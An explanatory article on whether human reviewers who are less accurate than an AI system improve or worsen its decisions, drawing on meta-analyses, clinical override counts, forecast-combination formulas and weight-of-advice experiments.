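# When weaker human overseers make AI decisions worse

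## Human review of a more accurate system: the setting and the basic finding

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person check an AI system's proposals before they take effect. The usual argument for it is that the person will catch the system's mistakes. But when the system is more accurate than the person, the person can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Whether review then improves or worsens decisions depends on how often each happens, and researchers have measured the outcome in well over a hundred experiments.

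On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash followed. This account comes from preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Texas law required the car to stay where it was, so the assistant's answer made the car's decision worse.

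The case is an imperfect example because the software asked for help, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished answer, and because the software was unreliable at this task. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that US regulators opened a new investigation covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, because the cars had kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. A human check on school buses was therefore reasonable. In this incident the check replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but a single incident doesn't show how often that happens.

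### The arrangement and its terms

An AI system proposes an answer, and a person who would be less accurate working alone makes the final decision by accepting or changing it. This person is the *overseer*, or reviewer, though a weaker AI model can also fill the role. An overseer *defers* by accepting the system's answer in place of their own judgment, and *overrides* by replacing it with another answer. Accepting every answer is called *plain deference*, and it gives the same accuracy as the AI alone. Any gain or loss relative to that accuracy therefore comes from the overrides.

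An overseer can err by accepting a wrong answer (*over-reliance*) or by rejecting a right one (*under-reliance*). Over-reliance leaves the system's error in place, so the result is no worse than it would have been without oversight. Only under-reliance can reduce accuracy below what the system achieves alone.

Researchers call it *complementarity*, or synergy, when a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. Many AI safety researchers hope for something similar from *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger AI system.

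### Three baselines, two tests

People working with an AI may be more accurate than people working alone, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call human augmentation in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. Complementarity is a stricter standard that requires the two together to be more accurate than either alone. If the AI alone is more accurate than people alone, a combined accuracy between those two levels is augmentation but not complementarity.

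An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, produced exactly this result. Participants saw an AI's predictions while judging whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The combination was 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone. For every hundred reviews, participants changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The same researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI to classify photographs of birds. In that task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

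Human–AI teams should be compared with unaided people when law, ethics or safety rules out letting the AI decide by itself. But if an organisation could simply let the AI's answers stand, outperforming unaided people is no reason to keep the reviewer. Published claims of success often blur the distinction between these two situations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, reports benefits for human–AI teams in most of them, but also inconsistent definitions of effectiveness. Vaccaro suspects that the confusion extends to practice, and warned in *Humans and AI*, a 2024 MIT Sloan press release, that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work.

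### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three baselines. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because one experiment can have several conditions or measures. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the collection closely fits the arrangement described above.

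The researchers converted accuracy rates, error scores and quality ratings to a single scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the table of their pooled results, a positive number means the combination did better.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Against humans alone | Against the better of the two |
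|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

On average, then, AI helped people, and the combination still fell short of whichever party was better alone. The 95% confidence interval for that shortfall runs from −0.39 to −0.07, which excludes zero but not a trivial effect. (Where the human is stronger, the last two columns measure the same quantity. The gap between +0.40 and +0.46 is a by-product of the statistical model, and when the authors fitted that subset separately both came to +0.39.)

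The most important result here is that teams of people and AI outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, the teams did much better than the people alone and much worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments were not randomly assigned to have stronger or weaker humans, and their tasks differed in many other ways.

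The effect of task type may partly reflect whether people or the AI are stronger at the task. Decision tasks ask people to choose among options or give a number, as in spotting deepfakes or diagnosing a patient, while creation tasks call for open-ended output such as a summary or an image. The difference between losses on decision tasks and gains on creation tasks was statistically significant, although the creation gain by itself was not distinguishable from zero. The authors attribute the difference to creative work mixing inspiration, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. But on creation tasks the combinations beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually stronger than the AI on those tasks. The authors tested each factor in a separate regression, so their analysis cannot separate the effect of task type from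 the effect of who is stronger.

Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answers and displaying its confidence, made no measurable difference. Experiments with explanations averaged −0.25 against the better of the human or the AI working alone, and those without explanations averaged −0.21. The average loss was smaller when the AI's confidence was displayed (−0.12, against −0.29 without it), but the difference could be due to chance. These averages cover very different designs, so a particular kind of explanation could still help or harm in a particular setting.

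These averages may not apply well to a given workplace, because about 98% of the variation among the effect sizes reflected real differences between experiments and conditions rather than sampling error. Of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning the team beat both of its members. Relative strength, task type and the other factors the authors coded explain some of the variation, but the authors say much of it remains unexplained.

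The loss also shrank over time. The effect was −0.56 in studies from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in the first half of 2023. As Recchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias*, a paper on scalable oversight, the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the trend may reflect slow progress in designing good combinations of people and AI. Their supplementary figures are also consistent with a more mundane explanation, that later experimenters more often picked tasks at which the AI was weaker than people. Between 2020 and 2022, the advantage of teams over people alone barely changed, while their advantage over the AI alone rose from slightly negative to +0.82.

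The paper lists further limits. It leaves out tasks that neither party can do alone, because they have no solo baseline. It pools doctors, students and crowdworkers. Its tasks are the ones researchers chose to study, which may not resemble the way firms or hospitals use AI. Its statistical checks found no sign of publication bias in the comparison with the better party, but did find it in the comparison with humans alone, so the +0.64 is probably too high. The comparison with the better party also sets a baseline that is slightly too high when the human and AI averages are close, because the higher of two measured averages may be partly due to luck. This matters much less where the AI leads by a wide margin.

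### Newer systems, newer reviews

The AI systems in these experiments are old. Many were simple statistical models, and 65 of the 370 effect sizes come from studies in which researchers only simulated an AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their release of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the earlier collection. People working with generative AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. But they again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

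The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI by itself. The rest cannot show whether the person added anything to it. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The effect is still negative despite the change in technology, but its size is uncertain, and its interval overlaps the 2024 one, so this does not show that the loss has grown. The automated method also carries risks. The authors checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

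Explanations had previously shown no significant effect, but in the newer studies they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The paper reports no matching gain over whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The same pattern would appear if people simply accepted more of a stronger system's answers. Assigning different sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance was associated with better results on both comparisons. The paper treats all such associations as exploratory and does not correct for the number of factors tested.

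Reviews in medicine support the same finding, but less strongly. Liu and colleagues examined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams that outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone were rarer than expected. Clinicians also did better when they weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that in studies that measured clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together, clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

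In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went further, arguing in the medical journal *JAMA* that keeping physicians in the loop to correct a superior AI "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises the essay and quotes the conclusion of a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that the essay cites in support: teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. That conclusion does not show that the teams did worse. The essay's prediction of harm relies on the 2024 meta-analysis, most of whose experiments lie outside medicine, and Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of the clinical evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four also have a stake in the answer, one as chief executive of a health-AI company and the other as an investor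 in that company and in OpenAI.

A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis raised a different objection, which applies to all of these averages. The referee's report, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, argued that institutions keep people in the loop for bail decisions or radiology because "we are worried about tail performance", meaning rare errors that do great harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and proposed weighting errors by the harm they do. Suppose that over 10,000 decisions a reviewer spoils 40 right answers, each causing 1 unit of harm, and stops a single error that would have caused 100. Accuracy falls, but total harm also falls, by 60 units. This benefit depends on the reviewer recognising the rare, serious error, an ability that average accuracy scores do not measure.

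## When adding a weaker judgment reduces error, and when it adds error

A person who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve its answers, but only if the person's errors differ enough from the system's and the person's opinion has no more influence than its accuracy justifies. Both conditions can be stated mathematically, and the math shows how little a weaker reviewer can help once the system is much more accurate.

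### The best weight for a numerical estimate

Suppose an AI system and a human judge both estimate a quantity, such as the length of a patient's hospital stay, and neither is systematically too high or too low. The standard deviations of their errors, s_A for the AI and s_J for the judge, measure how far off each typically is. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 when one's error doesn't help predict the other's, and close to 1 when both tend to miss in the same direction on the same cases.

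A final estimate that puts weight w on the AI and 1 − w on the judge has an error variance (the standard deviation squared) of

w²·s_A² + (1 − w)²·s_J² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_J·s_A

The first two terms are the parties' separate errors, which shrink because each weight is below 1. The third grows with the correlation, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight on the AI that makes the variance smallest:

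w = (s_J² − r·s_J·s_A) / (s_J² + s_A² − 2r·s_J·s_A)

This method comes from economic forecasting. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits Reid, and Bates and Granger, with the first general models of this kind in the late 1960s. The formula also shows when the weaker judge deserves any weight at all. The judge's share, 1 − w, is positive only if

r < s_A / s_J

If a judge is typically off by 10 units and an AI by 5, the judge's estimate deserves some weight only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5.

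| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Error at that weight | Error of a plain average | Break-even weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 3.95 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.47 | 5.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 4.84 | 6.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.61 | 1.00 |

With unrelated errors, the best weight on the AI is 0.8, and the typical error falls from 5 to about 4.5. The last column gives the weight below which the combination is worse than the AI alone. The variance is symmetrical around the best weight and equals the AI's own at a weight of 1, so it equals the AI's own again at twice the best weight minus 1, which is 0.6 here. A judge therefore improves on the AI only by giving it a weight between 0.6 and 1. The lower limit matters because people tend to give advice too little weight.

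At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the judge's answer is zero. Above 0.5, the best weight is negative, so the ideal estimate would lie on the opposite side of the AI's answer from the judge's.

These margins narrow quickly as the AI improves. If its typical error falls to 1 while the judge's stays at 10, the correlation between their errors must be below 0.1 for giving the judge any weight to help. Even with no correlation, the best combination reduces the error only from 1 to 0.995, and giving the judge more than 2% of the weight makes the estimate worse than the AI's alone.

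### When averaging beats choosing

A plain average does badly in the table, even though averaging two opinions is well-established advice. The expected squared error of an average is never larger than the mean of the two estimates' expected squared errors. But that only guarantees doing as well as the two estimates do on average, and a reviewer of a superior AI has to do as well as the AI.

Soll and Larrick (2009) modelled when people should average two estimates and when they should pick the one they think is better. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarises the model, in which the answer depends on the difference in ability, the chance that the judge correctly detects who is better, and how much information the two estimates share. Averaging is more accurate in most situations. Choosing is more accurate when the difference in ability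 is large and easy to see, and its advantage grows when both parties share a systematic bias, because averaging cannot remove an error that both make.

When the two parties' errors are unrelated, averaging beats the better estimate only if the weaker party's error variance is less than three times the stronger's, which means a typical error less than about 1.7 times as large. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit drops to 1.3 times. The judge in the example above is off by twice as much as the AI, so choosing the AI every time is better than averaging. But if the judge could not tell which estimate was better and picked at random, the expected variance would be 62.5, against 31.25 for the average. The judge would have to pick the AI at least 92% of the time to do better than averaging. Averaging is therefore useful when people don't know whom to trust, but they don't need it where tests have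 already established that the AI is much better.

A weighted average beats both strategies if the judge knows the two error variances. Bednarik and Schultze examined what happens when the judge gets these variances wrong, assuming unbiased and unrelated errors. In one of their illustrations, the judge overestimates their own relative accuracy by a factor of three. In the example, this judge would believe the AI's error variance is 75% of their own when it is really 25%. They would give the AI a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8 and end with an error of 5.15, slightly worse than the AI alone. By Bednarik and Schultze's formula, weighting does worse than the AI alone here once the judge overestimates their relative accuracy by a factor of more than about 2.7. When the AI is far more accurate than the judge, this threshold approaches 2, which corresponds to misjudging the ratio of typical errors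 by only about 40%.

Forecasters have the same difficulty even with long records. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that weights that ignore correlations have outperformed weights that account for them, because forecasters estimate the correlations poorly. In economic forecasting, supposedly optimal weights often do badly on new data, a problem called the forecast combination puzzle, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tries to reduce. Forecasters can fall back on equal weights because their sources are usually of similar quality. When an AI is much better than the judge, the simple fallback is to give the AI all the weight. In the example with unrelated errors, this gives up an improvement of about 0.5 but avoids an error that could be as high as 10.

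### Information the system lacks

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete model of correlation between two parties' errors. It treats each party's estimate as the average of equally informative clues drawn from a common pool. A party with more clues is more accurate, and two parties' errors are correlated to the extent that they rely on the same clues.

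In this model, an AI with 40 clues has a typical error half that of a judge with 10, as in the example. If they share no clues, their errors are uncorrelated and the AI's judgment should get 40/50, or 0.8, of the weight. If the AI already has all 10 of the judge's clues, the correlation is exactly 0.5 and the judge's judgment should get no weight. The condition r < s_A/s_J therefore means that the judge must have at least one clue that the AI lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient may meet this condition, but may not if they have only looked at the scan that the AI also read.

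A judge who knows something new can still add error by mishandling the overlap with what the AI knows. Amin and colleagues compare an ideal reasoner, who never loses by seeing a second opinion, with a person who knows exactly how accurate each party is but treats the two opinions as independent, a mistake psychologists call *correlation neglect*. In the example, this person always gives the AI a weight of 0.8. The result is better than the AI alone if the AI has five of the judge's 10 clues (an error of 4.90), and worse if it has all 10 (5.29). The break-even point is slightly above six shared clues.

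Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap between the AI's clues and the judge's depends mainly on the field of work. As an AI draws more clues from the same kind of data, the share that the judge also uses stays steady. If so, an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a judge who neglects the overlap. When the judge also uses one in eight of the AI's clues, this happens once the AI's error variance is about a fifth of the judge's. This conclusion assumes that people don't get better at using the AI, and new sensors or records would change the overlap.

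Measured correlations vary widely. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human predictions with those of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation of errors was 0.96. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate, with a typical error 0.94 times the human one, so the formula gives the human forecasts no weight. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, people were more accurate and the correlation was only 0.22. That is below the limit of 0.60, so the formula gives the AI's predictions some weight. Both comparisons are rough, since the formula assumes unbiased errors and the raw human forecasts on ForecastBench were badly calibrated. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the AI err differently from people, but the correlation turned negative in only one of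 12 combinations of prompt and task.

When the weaker judge is another AI model, shared errors may be a growing problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A more capable model is a better judge in one respect, but these findings suggest it is also more likely to miss errors that the system it checks has missed.

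### Yes-or-no decisions

A reviewer of a yes-or-no decision cannot meet the AI halfway and must either accept its answer or reverse it. Let a be the probability that the AI is right. Review corrects a share of the AI's wrong answers, the *catch rate*, and spoils a share of its right ones, the *false-override rate*. It raises accuracy only if

catch rate × (1 − a) > false-override rate × a

or, rearranged,

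catch rate / false-override rate > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the ratio of the AI's right answers to its wrong ones, which is 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. The reviewer therefore has 9 or 99 times as many chances to overturn a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

An AI with 90% accuracy gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of those errors but wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 right answers fixes 40 errors and introduces 45, so accuracy falls to 89.5%. This happens even though the reviewer is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. The table shows the same reviewer checking AI systems of different quality.

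| AI accuracy | Ratio needed | Errors fixed per 1,000 | Errors made per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 47.5 | 92.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 4 | 49.5 | 94.5% |

This reviewer raises the weakest system's accuracy by four percentage points and lowers the strongest system's by 4.5. Real reviewers might override the AI less often as it improved, which would reduce the loss. But the errors that remain in a better system are probably harder to spot, so reviewers would catch a smaller share of them.

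In other words, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be correct. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this condition Human Correction. The paper proves that it is necessary and sufficient for complementarity when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer and the reviewer never reverses an answer on which both agree.

A weaker reviewer who overrides the AI at every disagreement lowers the final accuracy to their own. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 69% of those. The reviewer has to pick out the other 31%. Suppose also that yes and no are equally likely at the outset and the AI is 90% sure of its answer. A reviewer with separate evidence should then reverse the AI only if that evidence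 alone makes them more than 90% sure of the opposite answer.

Campagner and colleagues collected the counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Catch rate | False-override rate | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed | Final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
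| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84% |
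| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80% |

In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the final decisions were worse than the AI's. In the knee study, radiologists fixed 203 of the AI's errors and made 249 new ones. In the three studies where the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate, the final decisions were better than those of either the clinicians or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many more experiments. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the rates may differ with real systems.

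Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. But their counts from those four studies indicate that most of the damage came from clinicians who trusted the AI too little. Clinicians kept their own wrong answer after seeing the AI's right one 1,339 times, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 169 times.

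### When some errors cost more

Review can lower accuracy and still reduce total harm, as with the rare, serious errors that the referee of the 2024 meta-analysis had in mind. With unequal costs, the condition becomes

catch rate / false-override rate > a / (1 − a) × (cost of an error made / cost of an error fixed)

The reviewer who fixed 40 errors and introduced 45 still reduced total harm if the average fixed error would have done more than 1.125 times as much harm as the average new one.

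The harm done by a wrong override often depends on its direction. Suppose an AI has cleared 1,000 scans as healthy and 10 of those patients have cancer. The same reviewer calls back four of the 10, along with about 50 healthy patients. Accuracy drops by roughly 4.5 percentage points. But if a missed cancer does 20 times the harm of a needless recall, the reviewer has prevented 80 units of harm and caused about 50. At that ratio, a reviewer who changes "healthy" to "ill" needs to be right only one time in 21 to break even, while one who cancels an alarm needs to be right 20 times in 21. A hospital with these priorities could let a weaker reviewer add alarms freely but almost never remove them.

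If an AI reports probabilities, lowering its alarm threshold is a cheaper way to recall more patients than adding a human reviewer, so operators should consider it first. The reviewer should have to outperform the AI with its threshold set according to the actual consequences of missed cases and false alarms. Otherwise, the reviewer may get credit for correcting a badly chosen threshold.

### What confidence can add

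Two separate pieces of evidence can be worth much more together than either is alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, using unrelated evidence. Taken alone, a flag from either means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because so few people have it. Flags from both raise the chance to 83%, which can justify treatment that neither flag could justify alone.

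*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such a combination can achieve. In the experiment, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 images. A Bayesian model, trained on images with known answers, then merged the answers and confidence of any two classifiers, human or network. The model represents each classifier's support for a category as a signal plus noise, and estimates how strongly the two classifiers' noise is correlated.

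The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. People and networks had difficulty with different images, which makes a mixed pair valuable. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used both parties' confidence and a record of which categories each tended to confuse.

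Steyvers and colleagues use an unusual standard for complementarity, under which a person plus a network must beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. The mixed pairs met this standard only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. With the correlations used for the paper's predictions, the formula requires the person's signal-to-noise ratio to be at least about 72% of the network's. Below that level, adding a second network is better than adding a person.

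The requirement is much weaker when the baseline is plain deference to a single network. The ideal mixed pair is always at least as accurate as the network alone, and the two are equally accurate only when the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker signal to the stronger, the same threshold as in the numerical case. But this assumes that a computer weights the two answers using both parties' records. No participant saw a network's answer or made a joint decision, so the results show how much useful information people had, but not whether they could have used it themselves.

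### The "no free lunch" theorem

Without such records, a sensible-looking rule for combining judgments can be less accurate than every party it combines. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers two or more parties who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each party is *calibrated*, meaning that of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability, 70% are yes. A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a yes or a no, and the only goal is to be right as often as possible. The paper proves that any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the *least* accurate party must, in essence, always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and siding with the more confident party all lack that guarantee.

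A small example built on their proof shows how this can happen. Of 11 patients, two are ill. The AI cannot tell these two from one of the healthy patients, so it gives all three a 67% chance of illness and correctly gives the other eight 0%. The judge can rule out illness in that one healthy patient but cannot tell the two ill patients from the other eight, so the judge gives all 10 a 20% chance. Both are calibrated. For the two ill patients, the average is 43%, and the judge is more confident that they are healthy (80%) than the AI is that they are ill (67%). Averaging the estimates and following the more confident one therefore both miss the two ill patients. The judge alone also makes two errors, and the AI alone makes one.

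If we add 11 more patients with the roles of the judge and the AI exchanged, each party alone makes three errors over all 22 patients, and each rule makes four. A reasonable rule for combining the judgments of two well-calibrated parties can therefore produce more errors than either party makes alone.

The theorem's one exception is that it is safe to override the usual party when another is completely certain, because a calibrated party that gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could therefore make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. Confidence of 95% is not enough, because a calibrated reviewer who is 95% sure is right in 95% of such cases overall, but may be right far less often when the AI disagrees, which is the only time an override changes the decision.

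The result is narrower than its name suggests. It shows that every such rule fails in some situation, but not how common those situations are. It assumes that the rule uses only the stated probabilities, so it does not cover a reviewer who finds a false statement in the AI's reasoning. It also assumes that answers are scored as right or wrong. If the score is squared error, averaging the probabilities is always at least as good as the worse party. It is unknown whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

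Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining judgments comes with guarantees. The first is that the parties err independently, which nobody can ensure for a person and an AI trained on human work. The second is a record of past cases showing who tends to be right when the two disagree. A system also needs such a record to send only selected cases to people. In the example, only the ill patients receive 67% from one party and 20% from the other, so a record of enough earlier patients would let anyone recognise the combination and make no errors.

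## How people weigh advice against their own opinion

The reviewer in the earlier example, whose typical error is twice the AI's, has to give the AI's answer more than 60% of the weight to do better than the AI alone. In experiments, people give advice only about 40% of the weight on average. They also tend to treat advice as new information when it is based on evidence they have already seen. This separate mistake can leave them worse off than if they had received no advice.

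### Measuring the weight of advice

In a judge–advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The experimenter then shows the judge an estimate from an advisor, which may be another participant, an expert or an algorithm, and asks for a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

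weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. A judge who goes from 150 to 152 after advice of 151 scores 2, so some researchers drop such cases or limit the values to between 0 and 1.

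*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Himmelstein and Budescu give 0.2 to 0.3 as the common range in earlier studies, so people may be more open to advice than those studies suggested. But Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record, so the true average may be somewhat below 0.39.

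The judges' age, gender and culture had no detectable effect on how much weight they gave advice, but the way experimenters described the advisor did. Judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality advisor, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one. Bailey and colleagues report a significant difference between the low and neutral conditions in their regression (p = 0.037) but treat the two as equal in their discussion. They also conclude that the advisor's apparent quality affected the weight and the advice's actual accuracy did not. That conclusion is weak, because they could code accuracy for only 35% of the effect sizes and left it out of their main model.

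Researchers usually compare these figures with 0.5, the best weight when judge and advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent. *Egocentric discounting* means favouring one's own first opinion by giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. By the 0.5 standard, people give almost the right weight to advice from advisors who seem good, but that standard is too low when an AI is much more accurate than its reviewer. The table shows the results of applying the measured weights to a reviewer with a typical error of 10 and an AI with a typical error of 5, again assuming independent errors.

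| Weight on the AI | Where the weight comes from | Typical final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reviewer alone | 10.0 |
| 0.32 | Advisor described as low quality | 7.0 |
| 0.37 | Advisor described neutrally | 6.6 |
| 0.39 | Average of all experiments | 6.4 |
| 0.48 | Advisor described as high quality | 5.7 |
| 0.80 | Best possible weight | 4.5 |
| 1 | AI alone | 5.0 |

The AI's advice cuts the average reviewer's error from 10 to 6.4. But an organisation that replaced the AI's estimates with this reviewer's final ones would see its error rise from 5 to 6.4. Even if reviewers gave the AI as much weight as people give to advisors who sound like experts, their estimates would be less accurate than the AI's alone. A reviewer who gives the AI a weight of 0.39 improves on it only if the AI's typical error is more than about two-thirds of their own.

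### Choosing and compromising

Few people move about two-fifths of the way towards every piece of advice, even though the average weight is 0.39. Soll and Larrick noticed that weights of advice cluster in three places: at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Himmelstein and Budescu found the same three clusters when they reanalysed data from three earlier studies. Their model therefore has two stages. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then, if compromising, decides how far to move.

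Different factors affect the two stages. In one of the reanalysed studies, participants estimated distances between European capitals. In the first stage, they often declined advice that was close to their initial estimate, perhaps because it seemed to confirm it. Their overall bias towards their own opinion came from the second stage, where those who compromised stayed too close to their initial estimate.

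*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension portfolios, shows how much the average weight on advice can depend on whether it includes people who keep their original choice. The mean weight on the AI's advice was 0.51 among investors who changed their portfolio, but 0.41 when the nearly one-fifth who changed nothing were included.

When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer, switching between these habits usually produces larger errors than giving the AI's estimate the same weight every time. Suppose the reviewer in the table keeps their own estimate in 35% of cases, adopts the AI's in 13% and averages the two in the other 52%. The average weight on the AI's estimate is still 0.39, but the typical error rises from 6.4 to 7.4. If the reviewer adopted the AI's estimate in 39% of cases and kept their own in the rest, the error would be 8.4. These figures assume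 that the reviewer's choices are unrelated to which estimate is closer to the truth. A reviewer who could tell when the AI was wrong would do better by choosing between the estimates, and that ability is the main reason to let people override a system.

### Why people discount advice

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but usually see only a number from the advisor. Bailey and colleagues cite studies in which people took more advice on difficult questions and on topics they said they knew little about, where they would have had fewer reasons of their own. Their own analysis fits this explanation. With a neutrally described advisor, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. If missing reasons were the whole problem, explaining an AI's answers should help, but in the 2024 meta-analysis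 by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no measurable difference to the quality of human–AI teams' decisions. This is only indirect evidence, because the meta-analysis did not measure how much weight people gave the advice.

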